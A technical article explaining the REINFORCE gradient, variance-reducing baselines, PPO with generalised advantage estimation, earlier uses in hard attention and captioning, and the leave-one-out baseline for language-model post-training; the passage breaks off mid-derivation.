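# REINFORCE with Group Baselines in Language-Model Post-Training

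## The REINFORCE gradient, baselines and PPO

REINFORCE trains a model that makes random, discrete choices. The training program samples a choice, measures a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded choices become more probable. Williams (1992) named the method and justified it mathematically in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. In 2024 and 2025 it became common again in the post-training of large language models, the stage that turns a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions. Lambert recalls in *Reinforcement Learning* that many early projects had instead built on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a more elaborate descendant of REINFORCE, because ChatGPT's developers were widely understood to have used a variant of it. Several earlier studies had also reported that REINFORCE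 is too noisy for text, where a model picks from many thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) at every step. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Back to Basics* that those failures came from models with random or weak starting points. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, and in that setting they found that plain REINFORCE did better than PPO.

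### Why sampling blocks backpropagation

Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from a measure of error to every parameter. Each step of the computation must be differentiable, so that a small change in a parameter causes a small and predictable change in the result. Sampling a token is not differentiable. The network's token probabilities vary smoothly with its parameters, but the program then draws one token at random, and after a small change in a parameter the drawn token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. There are no intermediate tokens between "cat" and "dog", so the reward has no derivative with respect to the token. The same problem occurs in an image model that picks one location to look at and in a program that designs neural networks by choosing layer types.

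Williams noted that if a discrete output is treated as continuous and the reward is nonlinear in it, differentiating the reward may give a result unrelated to the derivative that training requires. Suppose a unit outputs $y=1$ with probability $p$ and $y=0$ otherwise, and the reward is $y^2$. The expected reward is $p$, so its true derivative with respect to $p$ is 1. Differentiating the reward with respect to $y$ gives $2y$, which averages $2p$. A reward of $y^3$ has the same values at 0 and 1, so the true derivative is still 1, but the same procedure gives $3p$. A continuous output can often be written as a differentiable function of the parameters and independent noise, which avoids this problem, but a discrete choice cannot. For example, a normally distributed output can be written as $\mu+\sigma z$, where $z$ is a random number that does not depend on the parameters, so derivatives pass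 through to $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

### The score-function gradient

REINFORCE differentiates the probability of the choice and leaves the choice itself alone. Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy, meaning the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which for one prompt is

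$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The parameters enter only through the probabilities, so differentiating gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

This is correct but useless in practice, because the sum runs over every possible response and its terms carry no probabilities, so sampling from the policy cannot estimate it directly. The derivative of a logarithm supplies what is missing. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, it follows that $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, and substituting gives

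$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so the mean of the bracketed product over a few sampled responses estimates it. The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the score function, points in the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of the sampled response. Backpropagation can compute it because the probability of a fixed response is a smooth function of the parameters. The reward only multiplies this vector, so it doesn't need to be differentiable and can come from a human rating or a program that returns pass or fail.

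Williams wrote the update for each weight as $\Delta w=\alpha(r-b)e$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $r$ the reward, $b$ a baseline and $e$ the score. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this product ("REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility"). His central theorem is that with one constant learning rate for all weights, the average update equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. Because the theorem concerns only the average update, it does not guarantee speed or convergence. Williams reported that the method was generally very slow even when it succeeded.

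### Baselines and variance

The slowness comes largely from variance: the estimate is right on average, but a single sample can be far off. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward can reduce the noise without shifting the average. The subtraction changes the expected estimate by the expectation of $b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and if $b$ does not depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=b\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

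The probabilities sum to 1 for any parameters, so the derivative of their sum is zero. The first step of the proof moves $b$ outside the sum, which is valid because $b$ does not depend on $y$. A baseline that varied with $y$ would have to stay inside, and the terms would no longer cancel in general. The baseline may still depend on the prompt, and it may be random. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that it may use the rewards of other, independently sampled responses to the same prompt, as the leave-one-out baseline does.

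A two-outcome example shows how noisy the gradient estimate can be without a baseline. A policy chooses A with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the sigmoid function, and otherwise chooses B. A earns a reward of 10 and B a reward of 9. The score is $1-p$ when the policy samples A and $-p$ when it samples B. At $\theta=0$ the two choices are equally likely, so the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. The gradient estimate is then $10\times0.5=5$ after A and $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$ after B. The mean is 0.25, which is the true gradient. The variance is $4.75^2$, or about 22.6, so the standard deviation is 19 times the true gradient. It would take 361 samples to reduce the standard error of the mean to the size of the gradient.

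Subtracting a baseline of 9.5 changes the rewards to 0.5 and −0.5. The estimate is then $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ after A and $(-0.5)\times(-0.5)=0.25$ after B, so a single sample of either gives the exact gradient.

The baseline affects the behaviour of training as well as its noise. When all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every update makes the sampled choice more probable, even when it is the worse one. Williams described the result as a biased random walk, which drifts towards the better choice but has some chance of settling permanently on the worse one. If choice A earns a reward of 10 and choice B earns 9, any baseline between 9 and 10 prevents this, because sampling A then raises its probability and sampling B lowers its probability.

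At $\theta=0$ the best baseline happens to be the mean reward, but this does not hold in general. Writing $s$ for the score, the variance of a single-sample estimate (summed over the parameters) and the baseline that minimises it are

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2,\qquad b^{*}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert s\rVert^2\big]}.$$

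The optimal baseline, which minimises variance, is an average of rewards that gives more weight to responses with large scores. If the policy in the example already chooses A 90% of the time, the mean reward is 9.9 but the optimal baseline is 9.1, because the rare choice B has a score nine times as large as that of A. The practical value of using the optimal baseline is uncertain. Williams cited simulations by Peter Dayan in which it was only slightly faster than the mean reward, and it is harder to estimate. Han and Hu argue that the gap may be wide for language models, since longer responses tend to have larger scores and length often correlates with reward.

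### Where reinforcement learning enters post-training

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token in a large body of text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers to instructions. The fine-tuned model is the starting policy for reinforcement learning.

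Training also requires a reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. Its training loss is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_+)-r(x,y_-)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $y_+$ the preferred response and $y_-$ the rejected one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the subsequent reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which a program computes by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, added a training stage that used verifiable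 rewards on about 10,000 prompts.

In the last stage the policy generates responses, the reward model or checker scores them, and a method such as REINFORCE or PPO updates the parameters. RLHF normally adds a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

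where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reason for it is that a reward model is only reliable near the kind of text on which it was trained. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial in RLHF, because optimising the reward model without it makes the policy's text less coherent. In training on verifiable rewards the penalty has become less common, according to Lambert, and many developers turn it off.

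Since the divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, it can go into the reward of each response:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

With $\beta=0.05$, a response that is 1,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model has its reward reduced by about 0.35. This combined reward depends on $\theta$, whereas the derivation of the gradient assumed that the reward did not. The dependence adds a term to the gradient equal to $-\beta$ times the expected score. The expected score is zero, by the same argument that proved baselines unbiased, so the REINFORCE estimate remains valid.

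### One action or many

A response can be treated as a single action, chosen from the enormous set of possible texts, or as a sequence of actions, one per token. In the token view, the state at step $t$ is the prompt together with all tokens so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward is zero until the policy produces the end-of-response token.

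For plain REINFORCE the two views give the same gradient. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_{<2})+\dots+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T}).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before token $t$. Multiplying the whole sum by $R-b$ gives every token the same credit or blame. If a thousand-token solution fails because of one mistake at token 600, the update discourages the 599 correct tokens before it as strongly as it discourages the mistake. These errors cancel when averaged over many samples, but that takes time. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for sequences especially slow and attributed this to the uniform spreading of credit.

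When each token is treated as an action, the baseline can change from token to token, as long as it depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because the proof for baselines also works for a single token with everything before it held fixed.

### PPO's critic and generalised advantage estimation

PPO gets such a baseline from a critic, a second trained network. The critic predicts the total reward still to come, $V(s_t)$, from the state $s_t$ before token $t$. A good critic's prediction would fall sharply at token 600, showing that the mistake happened there. The policy update uses the advantage, which is how much better or worse a token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point.

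One estimate of the advantage is $R-V(s_t)$, the final reward minus the prediction. It adds no bias however poor the critic is, but it carries the randomness of every token generated afterwards. Another looks only one step ahead:

$$\delta_t=V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),$$

with the final reward taking the place of $V(s_{t+1})$ at the last token. Using a prediction in place of the reward obtained later is called bootstrapping. It removes most of the noise but introduces bias wherever the critic is wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regarded bias as the more serious fault. More samples reduce variance, whereas a biased estimate can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited data.

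Their generalised advantage estimation (GAE) covers the range between the two with a parameter $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. In the form that *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, gives for a response with one reward at the end, it is

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots+\lambda^{T-t}\delta_T.$$

At $\lambda=0$ only the one-step difference remains. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs and leave $R-V(s_t)$. The general formula also contains a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards, but language-model training normally sets it to 1. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) presents the same estimator as a weighted average of advantages that look $k=1,2,3,\dots$ steps ahead before relying on the critic, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$. Code can compute it in one pass from the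 last token to the first, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$.

For example, a three-token response earns a reward of 1, and the critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. The one-step differences are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6, and the advantages are as follows.

| Token | Critic's prediction | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
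| Second | 0.7 | −0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The update lowers the second token's probability at $\lambda=0$, because the critic's prediction fell after that token, but raises it at $\lambda=1$, because the response eventually succeeded. If the critic is accurate, the token was a bad one that later tokens made up for, and $\lambda=0$ gives the right update. If the critic is wrong, the update at $\lambda=0$ makes a good token less likely.

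The critic learns alongside the policy. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual loss, which is the squared difference between the critic's new prediction and a fixed target. The target is the critic's old prediction plus the estimated advantage. At $\lambda=1$, it equals the reward the response received.

The best $\lambda$ depends on how noisy the problem is and how good the critic is. Ahmadian and colleagues used PPO with $\lambda$ set to 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$, which uses no bootstrapping, and fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased. In that experiment, the harm from the critic's bias outweighed the benefit of its noise reduction.

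### The clipped objective

PPO differs from REINFORCE in a second respect, the reuse of samples. Generating responses is expensive, so PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the batch, and PPO corrects for the difference with the importance ratio

$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

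where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Maximising $\rho_t\hat A_t$ without restraint can push the ratio very far from 1 on the evidence of a single batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, therefore proposed to maximise the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

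where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2.

If a token had probability 0.10 when the old policy sampled it and has a positive advantage, the objective rises with the token's probability until that reaches 0.12. Above 0.12 the gradient is zero, so the token no longer affects the update. If the advantage is negative, the token stops affecting the update once its probability falls below 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If the probability of the token with the positive advantage has dropped to 0.05, the unclipped term is smaller than the clipped one, so its gradient stays active and pushes the probability back up.

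At the first step on a fresh batch, every ratio equals 1, and the gradient of $\rho_t\hat A_t$ is $\hat A_t$ times the token's score. With $\lambda=1$, that first step is REINFORCE with a learned baseline for each token. Clipping affects only the later steps. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\varepsilon=0.2$, while the same objective with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39. Their policies were small networks trained from scratch, a far less stable starting point than a pretrained language model.

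### Models in memory

PPO in its full RLHF form keeps up to four models loaded at once:

- the policy, which generates the responses and learns from them;
- the critic, usually another copy of the language model, adapted to output one number per token, which also learns throughout;
- the reward model, which scores finished responses and stays fixed;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, which supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.

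The policy and the critic use the most memory per parameter, because training them requires storing gradients and optimiser state as well as the parameters. A verifiable reward removes the need for a reward model, and training without a KL penalty removes the need for a reference model. The critic can be removed only if the baseline comes from another source. Both the leave-one-out method and GRPO compute the baseline from the rewards of several responses to the same prompt.

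## Hard attention and early text generation: how variance was controlled

Before large language models, researchers used REINFORCE to train vision models that select which parts of an image to process, generative models with hidden discrete variables, and small networks that generate captions and translations. Noisy gradient estimates were the main obstacle in each case, and researchers spent much of their effort reducing the noise. Several baselines now common in language-model training first appeared in these systems.

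### Hard and soft attention

An attention mechanism lets a neural network use some parts of its input more than others. Suppose an image model divides a photograph into $L$ regions, computes a feature vector $a_i$ for each, and gives the regions weights $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_L$ that sum to 1. Hard attention treats the weights as probabilities, samples one region and passes on only its features. Soft attention passes on the weighted average of all of them:

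$$z_{\text{hard}}=a_s\ \text{ with } s\sim\alpha,\qquad z_{\text{soft}}=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_i a_i.$$

If a region with a dog has weight 0.7 and a region with a ball has weight 0.3, hard attention passes on the dog's features 70% of the time and the ball's features otherwise. Soft attention always passes on a 70/30 mixture of the two. The mixture varies smoothly with the weights, so backpropagation can train the whole network. With hard attention, backpropagation can still train the layers that process the chosen region, but it cannot compute how the result would have changed if the model had chosen another region. REINFORCE estimates the gradient for the selection probabilities instead.

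Hard attention is attractive because the network only has to process what it selects. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) describes an image classifier that processes a series of "glimpses", each a small sharp patch surrounded by progressively coarser ones. A recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier inputs from step to step, combines the glimpses. At each step it also outputs the centre of a normal distribution, from which the program draws the coordinates of the next glimpse. After a fixed number of glimpses, the model classifies the object. The reward is 1 if the classification is correct and 0 otherwise, and individual glimpses receive no separate reward.

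The baseline predicts this reward from the recurrent network's current state. It is trained the same way as PPO's critic with $\lambda=1$.

REINFORCE trained only the part of the model that chooses locations. The correct label of every training image was known, so supervised learning could train the classifier and, through backpropagation, the layers that process and combine the glimpses. In reinforcement learning for a language model, by contrast, the noisy gradient estimate updates every parameter being trained.

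On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, Mnih and colleagues' model had an error rate of 1.29% with six glimpses of 8 by 8 pixels. The error rate was 1.35% for a conventional network that saw the whole image and 42.85% with a single random glimpse. On larger images cluttered with fragments of other digits, the model had an error rate of 10.83% with eight glimpses, compared with 16.51% for a convolutional network with about as many parameters. Mnih and colleagues did not report results without the baseline, so its contribution is unknown. They also tried having the model choose glimpse locations from a fixed list, but found this difficult to learn with more than 25 options.

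### Captioning with both kinds of attention

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, trained caption generators with hard and with soft attention, which allows a comparison. Their model divides an image into 196 regions and attends afresh before each word. In the hard version, the reward is the log-probability that the model gives to the human-written caption $y$ after sampling the regions $s$. The update is the average over samples of

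$$\nabla\log p(y\mid s,a)+\lambda_r\big(\log p(y\mid s,a)-b\big)\nabla\log p(s\mid a)+\lambda_e\nabla H.$$

The first term is ordinary backpropagation through the word predictions, and the second is REINFORCE for the choice of regions. $H$ is the entropy of the selection probabilities, which is largest when all regions are equally likely. The constants $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_e$ weight the last two terms.

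The baseline $b$ is a moving average of the reward. After each training batch, the program sets it to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the latest reward. Controllers in neural architecture search later used the same kind of baseline. This method takes almost no computation, but the baseline is the same for every image. If a caption is unusually hard to predict, the reward falls below the average whichever regions the model samples, and the update makes those regions less likely to be chosen again.

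Two further measures made training more robust. The entropy bonus discouraged the model from settling early on a few regions. The program also replaced the sampled region with its expected value, the weighted average of the regions, with 50% probability for each image, which turned hard attention into soft attention for that image. This removes the sampling noise, but it biases the combined gradient estimate because soft attention is a different computation from the one the hard model performs.

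The table gives the scores on three collections of captioned photographs. BLEU-4 measures how many sequences of up to four words a caption shares with human-written captions, and METEOR is another automatic measure of similarity to them. Higher is better for both.

| Dataset | BLEU-4, soft | BLEU-4, hard | METEOR, soft | METEOR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 19.5 | 21.3 | 18.93 | 20.30 |
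| Flickr30k | 19.1 | 19.9 | 18.49 | 18.46 |
| MS COCO | 24.3 | 25.0 | 23.90 | 23.04 |

Hard attention had the higher BLEU-4 score on every dataset, while soft attention had the higher METEOR score on the two larger ones. The comparison isn't clean, because the soft model also had a learned gate on its attention and a penalty that encouraged it to cover the whole image. Still, REINFORCE could match a differentiable alternative on this task. It needed a baseline, an entropy bonus and frequent use of soft attention to do so, whereas soft attention needed only backpropagation.

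### Baselines from latent-variable models

A latent-variable model explains each observation $x$, such as an image, through hidden variables $h$ that do not appear in the data. Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, trained models whose hidden variables are binary. A separate inference network looks at the image and samples values for them from a distribution $Q(h\mid x)$. The reward for a sample is

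$$l(x,h)=\log P(x,h)-\log Q(h\mid x),$$

where $P$ is the generative model. Since $\log P(x,h)=\log P(h\mid x)+\log P(x)$, part of the reward depends on the image alone. An image that the model finds improbable lowers the reward of every sample, and subtracting one constant for all images cannot correct for that.

Mnih and Gregor therefore trained a small network $C(x)$ to predict the reward from the image, and subtracted both this prediction and a running mean $c$ from the reward. They then divided the result by a running estimate of its standard deviation whenever that estimate exceeded 1. GRPO similarly divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within one group.

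On handwritten digits, training made barely any progress without these three techniques and worked best with all of them. The input-dependent baseline mattered least, so the experiment only modestly supports making baselines specific to the input. However, digit images are fairly alike, and the benefit should be larger where inputs differ more in difficulty.

Mnih and Rezende (2016), in *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, replaced the learned baseline with one computed from other samples. Their method, VIMCO, draws $K$ samples for the same observation. If $f_i$ measures how well sample $i$ explains the observation, the objective is the expected value of

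$$\hat L=\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_i\Big).$$

Plain REINFORCE would multiply the score of every sample by the same $\hat L$, so a poor sample would get as much credit as a good one drawn alongside it. VIMCO instead asks how much each sample contributed. For sample $j$, it replaces $f_j$ with an average $\hat f_{-j}$ of the other values, recomputes the objective and takes the difference:

$$A_j=\hat L-\log\frac1K\Big(\sum_{i\neq j}f_i+\hat f_{-j}\Big).$$

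Suppose three samples have values 8, 1 and 1. Then $\hat L=\log(10/3)\approx1.20$. Replacing the 8 with the geometric mean of the other two values gives $\log 1=0$, so that sample has an advantage of 1.20. The same calculation gives each of the other samples an advantage of about −0.17. Mnih and Rezende found that the geometric mean worked slightly better than the arithmetic mean. The gradient estimate remains unbiased because each sample's replacement value depends only on the other samples, which are independent of it.

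If the objective is the plain average of rewards, without the logarithm, the same substitution with an arithmetic mean gives

$$A_j=\frac1K\Big(R_j-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq j}R_i\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the reward minus the leave-one-out baseline, and the factor $1/K$ averages over the samples.

Mnih and Rezende compared VIMCO with the earlier learned baseline on the same multi-sample objective. With two samples, the negative log-likelihood of test images (lower is better) was 93.5 for VIMCO and 93.6 for the learned baseline. With 50 samples, VIMCO improved to 91.9 and the learned baseline worsened to 96.2. With ten samples, VIMCO's average advantage was a third as large as the learned baseline's, which suggests that its gradient variance was almost ten times lower.

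Lawson, Chiu and colleagues (2017) brought the multi-sample baseline back to hard attention in *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference*. They trained a speech recogniser that decides at each step whether to output a speech sound or move on to the next piece of audio. With REINFORCE and a leave-one-out baseline, it misrecognised 20.5% of sounds, compared with 21.5% for an earlier version with learned baselines. They noted that the leave-one-out baseline rewards or punishes all the decisions in a sample together. They also tried a baseline that changes over time, comparing the reward still to come with what other samples earned after outputting the same number of sounds. This lowered the error rate to 20.0% on clean speech, but results were mixed on three sets of recordings with a second speaker. Language-model responses usually lack such a point of comparison, because two solutions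 to a mathematics problem may have covered quite different steps by their 200th token.

### MIXER and self-critical training

Developers usually trained text generators with supervised learning on human-written text, which has two weaknesses. The model learns to continue correct text but not its own output, which may contain mistakes. It also learns to predict single words, whereas developers judge complete outputs with measures such as BLEU. REINFORCE addresses both weaknesses because it trains on the model's own samples and can use any score as the reward.

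Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, could not get REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a randomly initialised model. Their method, MIXER, starts from a model already trained with supervised learning and introduces REINFORCE gradually. For a 15-word sentence, it might first use supervised learning on the first 12 words and REINFORCE on the last three, then supervised learning on the first nine and REINFORCE on the last six, and so on until REINFORCE covers the whole sentence. The baseline is a linear function of the network's internal state that predicts the final reward at each word.

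Ranzato and colleagues also tested a differentiable relaxation, which avoids sampling by feeding back into the network a weighted mixture of the most probable words instead of a single word.

| Task and measure | Supervised learning | Relaxation | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.78 | 16.22 |
| Translation (BLEU-4) | 17.74 | 17.77 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning (BLEU-4) | 27.8 | 26.42 | 29.16 |

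MIXER did best on all three tasks, and the relaxation was no better than supervised learning. The relaxed model still trained on word-by-word prediction, while MIXER trained directly on the final measure, so this result does not prove that relaxations fail on text. Later translation experiments with a constant reward cast doubt on how much of such gains comes from the reward.

MIXER was delicate in practice. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) reports that it was very sensitive to the schedule, the learning rate and the settings of the baseline. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, found a simpler baseline that needs no training. For each image, their program generates one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step. The update is

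$$\big(r(y)-r(\hat y)\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $y$ is the sampled caption and $\hat y$ the greedy one. A sampled caption becomes more probable only if it scores higher than the caption that the model would produce in normal use. The greedy caption does not depend on the sampled one, so it introduces no bias. ReMax later used the same baseline for language models.

The reward was CIDEr, a score for agreement with several human captions of the same image. On the public leaderboard for the MS COCO dataset, a combination of four models scored 114.7, up from a previous best of 104.9. In a more informative comparison over four random seeds, REINFORCE averaged 110.4 with no baseline, 113.2 with a learned baseline and 113.8 with the greedy baseline. Training started from a supervised model that scored about 98. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising the reward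 from this competent start, and the baseline added about three points.

Rennie and colleagues also tried a separate baseline for every word, obtained by completing each partial caption greedily, but it brought no significant further gain. Another of their experiments was an early example of the risk of proxy rewards. When they trained a simpler model on METEOR instead of CIDEr, its METEOR score rose from 24.1 to 25.9, but its CIDEr score fell from 90.9 to 80.5.

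### What a language model's response permits

In language-model training, the baseline can depend on the prompt, because the prompt is fixed before the response begins. Input-specific baselines should matter more for prompts than for digit images, since prompts vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a policy solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A shared baseline of 0.5 gives every response an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5. Separate baselines of 0.9 and 0.1 reduce the average squared advantage from 0.25 to 0.09. The largest updates then come from the unlikely outcomes, a failure on the easy problem or a success on the hard one.

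A program can also sample several texts from the same prompt and use their rewards to compute a baseline. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) used the mean reward of 15 sampled translations of a sentence. For captioning, Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, replaced the greedy baseline with the leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other captions sampled for the same image. Kool and colleagues had also studied this baseline in 2019. With five captions per image, a transformer model's CIDEr score rose from 126.6 to 129.6, and another model's gradient variance was lower throughout training. With only one other caption as the baseline, however, that second model scored slightly lower than with the greedy baseline (122.1 against 122.7), because a single reward is a noisy estimate of the average.

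Generating extra outputs for the baseline takes time, far more for a long chain of reasoning than for a ten-word caption. In agent tasks, the program must also be able to return the environment to the same starting state.

Pretraining provides a competent starting model. Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the difference between a trained model and a random one with perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. On one of their datasets, it was about 50 for the trained model and about 10,000 for the random one. But a model that writes competent text can still fail at a particular task. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one in 625 groups of 16 responses contains a correct one. In all the other groups, every reward is zero, so the leave-one-out advantages are also zero and the policy learns nothing from them.

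A differentiable relaxation works inside language models, where attention layers compute weighted averages. It mostly doesn't work for their output. For example, a test suite cannot run a program in which one token is 70% "plus" and 30% "minus".

Because the intermediate reasoning does not have to be readable, researchers have tried letting the model feed a mixture of tokens back into itself at each reasoning step and write ordinary text only for the answer. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) notes that backpropagation through all the reasoning steps is possible in principle but computationally demanding. Its method instead adds random noise to the mixtures and trains with reinforcement learning. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) makes the related point that deterministic reasoning steps provide no exploration for a policy gradient.

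The Gumbel-Softmax technique adds random noise to the token scores before converting them into weights. The resulting mixtures are random but have a known probability density, so an algorithm such as PPO can compute importance ratios for them. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) combines the technique with GRPO, and *LEPO* (2026) uses it for a series of reasoning steps before sampling a discrete answer.

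## The leave-one-out baseline and the case against PPO

RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, avoids the need for a critic by sampling several responses to the same prompt and using the mean reward of the others as the baseline for each response. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019) presented the method in a workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, and later credited the baseline to Mnih and Rezende, who had developed VIMCO. *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation* (2021) traces it back to Salimans and Knowles in 2014. Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to RLHF in 2024, as part of a broader argument that PPO is needlessly complicated for language models.

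Kool and colleagues tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest tour through a set of points. Their network takes the coordinates of 20 points and outputs an order in which to visit them. Some training runs sampled a single tour per problem and used either a batch average or the greedy tour as the baseline. Others sampled several tours per problem and computed each tour's baseline from the lengths of the others. They found that sampling several tours gave the same performance with less training data. It also saves computation, because the part of the network that processes the coordinates runs only once per problem. A language model can likewise process a prompt once for a group of responses.

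They improved the results further by sampling without replacement, so that no tour appeared twice. Samples drawn this way are not independent, so using the simple average of the others as a baseline would bias the gradient estimate. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) derived the necessary correction in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*. Avoiding duplicates helps when a model has few plausible outputs, because repeated samples waste computation. Two long language-model responses are rarely identical, so RLOO for language models samples independently and needs no correction.

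### Why the estimator is unbiased

Suppose the policy generates $G$ independent responses $y_1,\dots,y_G$ to prompt $x$. Let $R_i$ be the reward of response $i$ and $s_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ its score. The leave-one-out estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i-b_i)\,s_i,\qquad b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

The expected value of $R_is_i$ is the true gradient, as in plain REINFORCE. The baseline therefore adds no bias if $b_is_i$ averages zero. It is a sum of terms $R_js_i$ in which $j$ and $i$ are different responses, and since these are independent,

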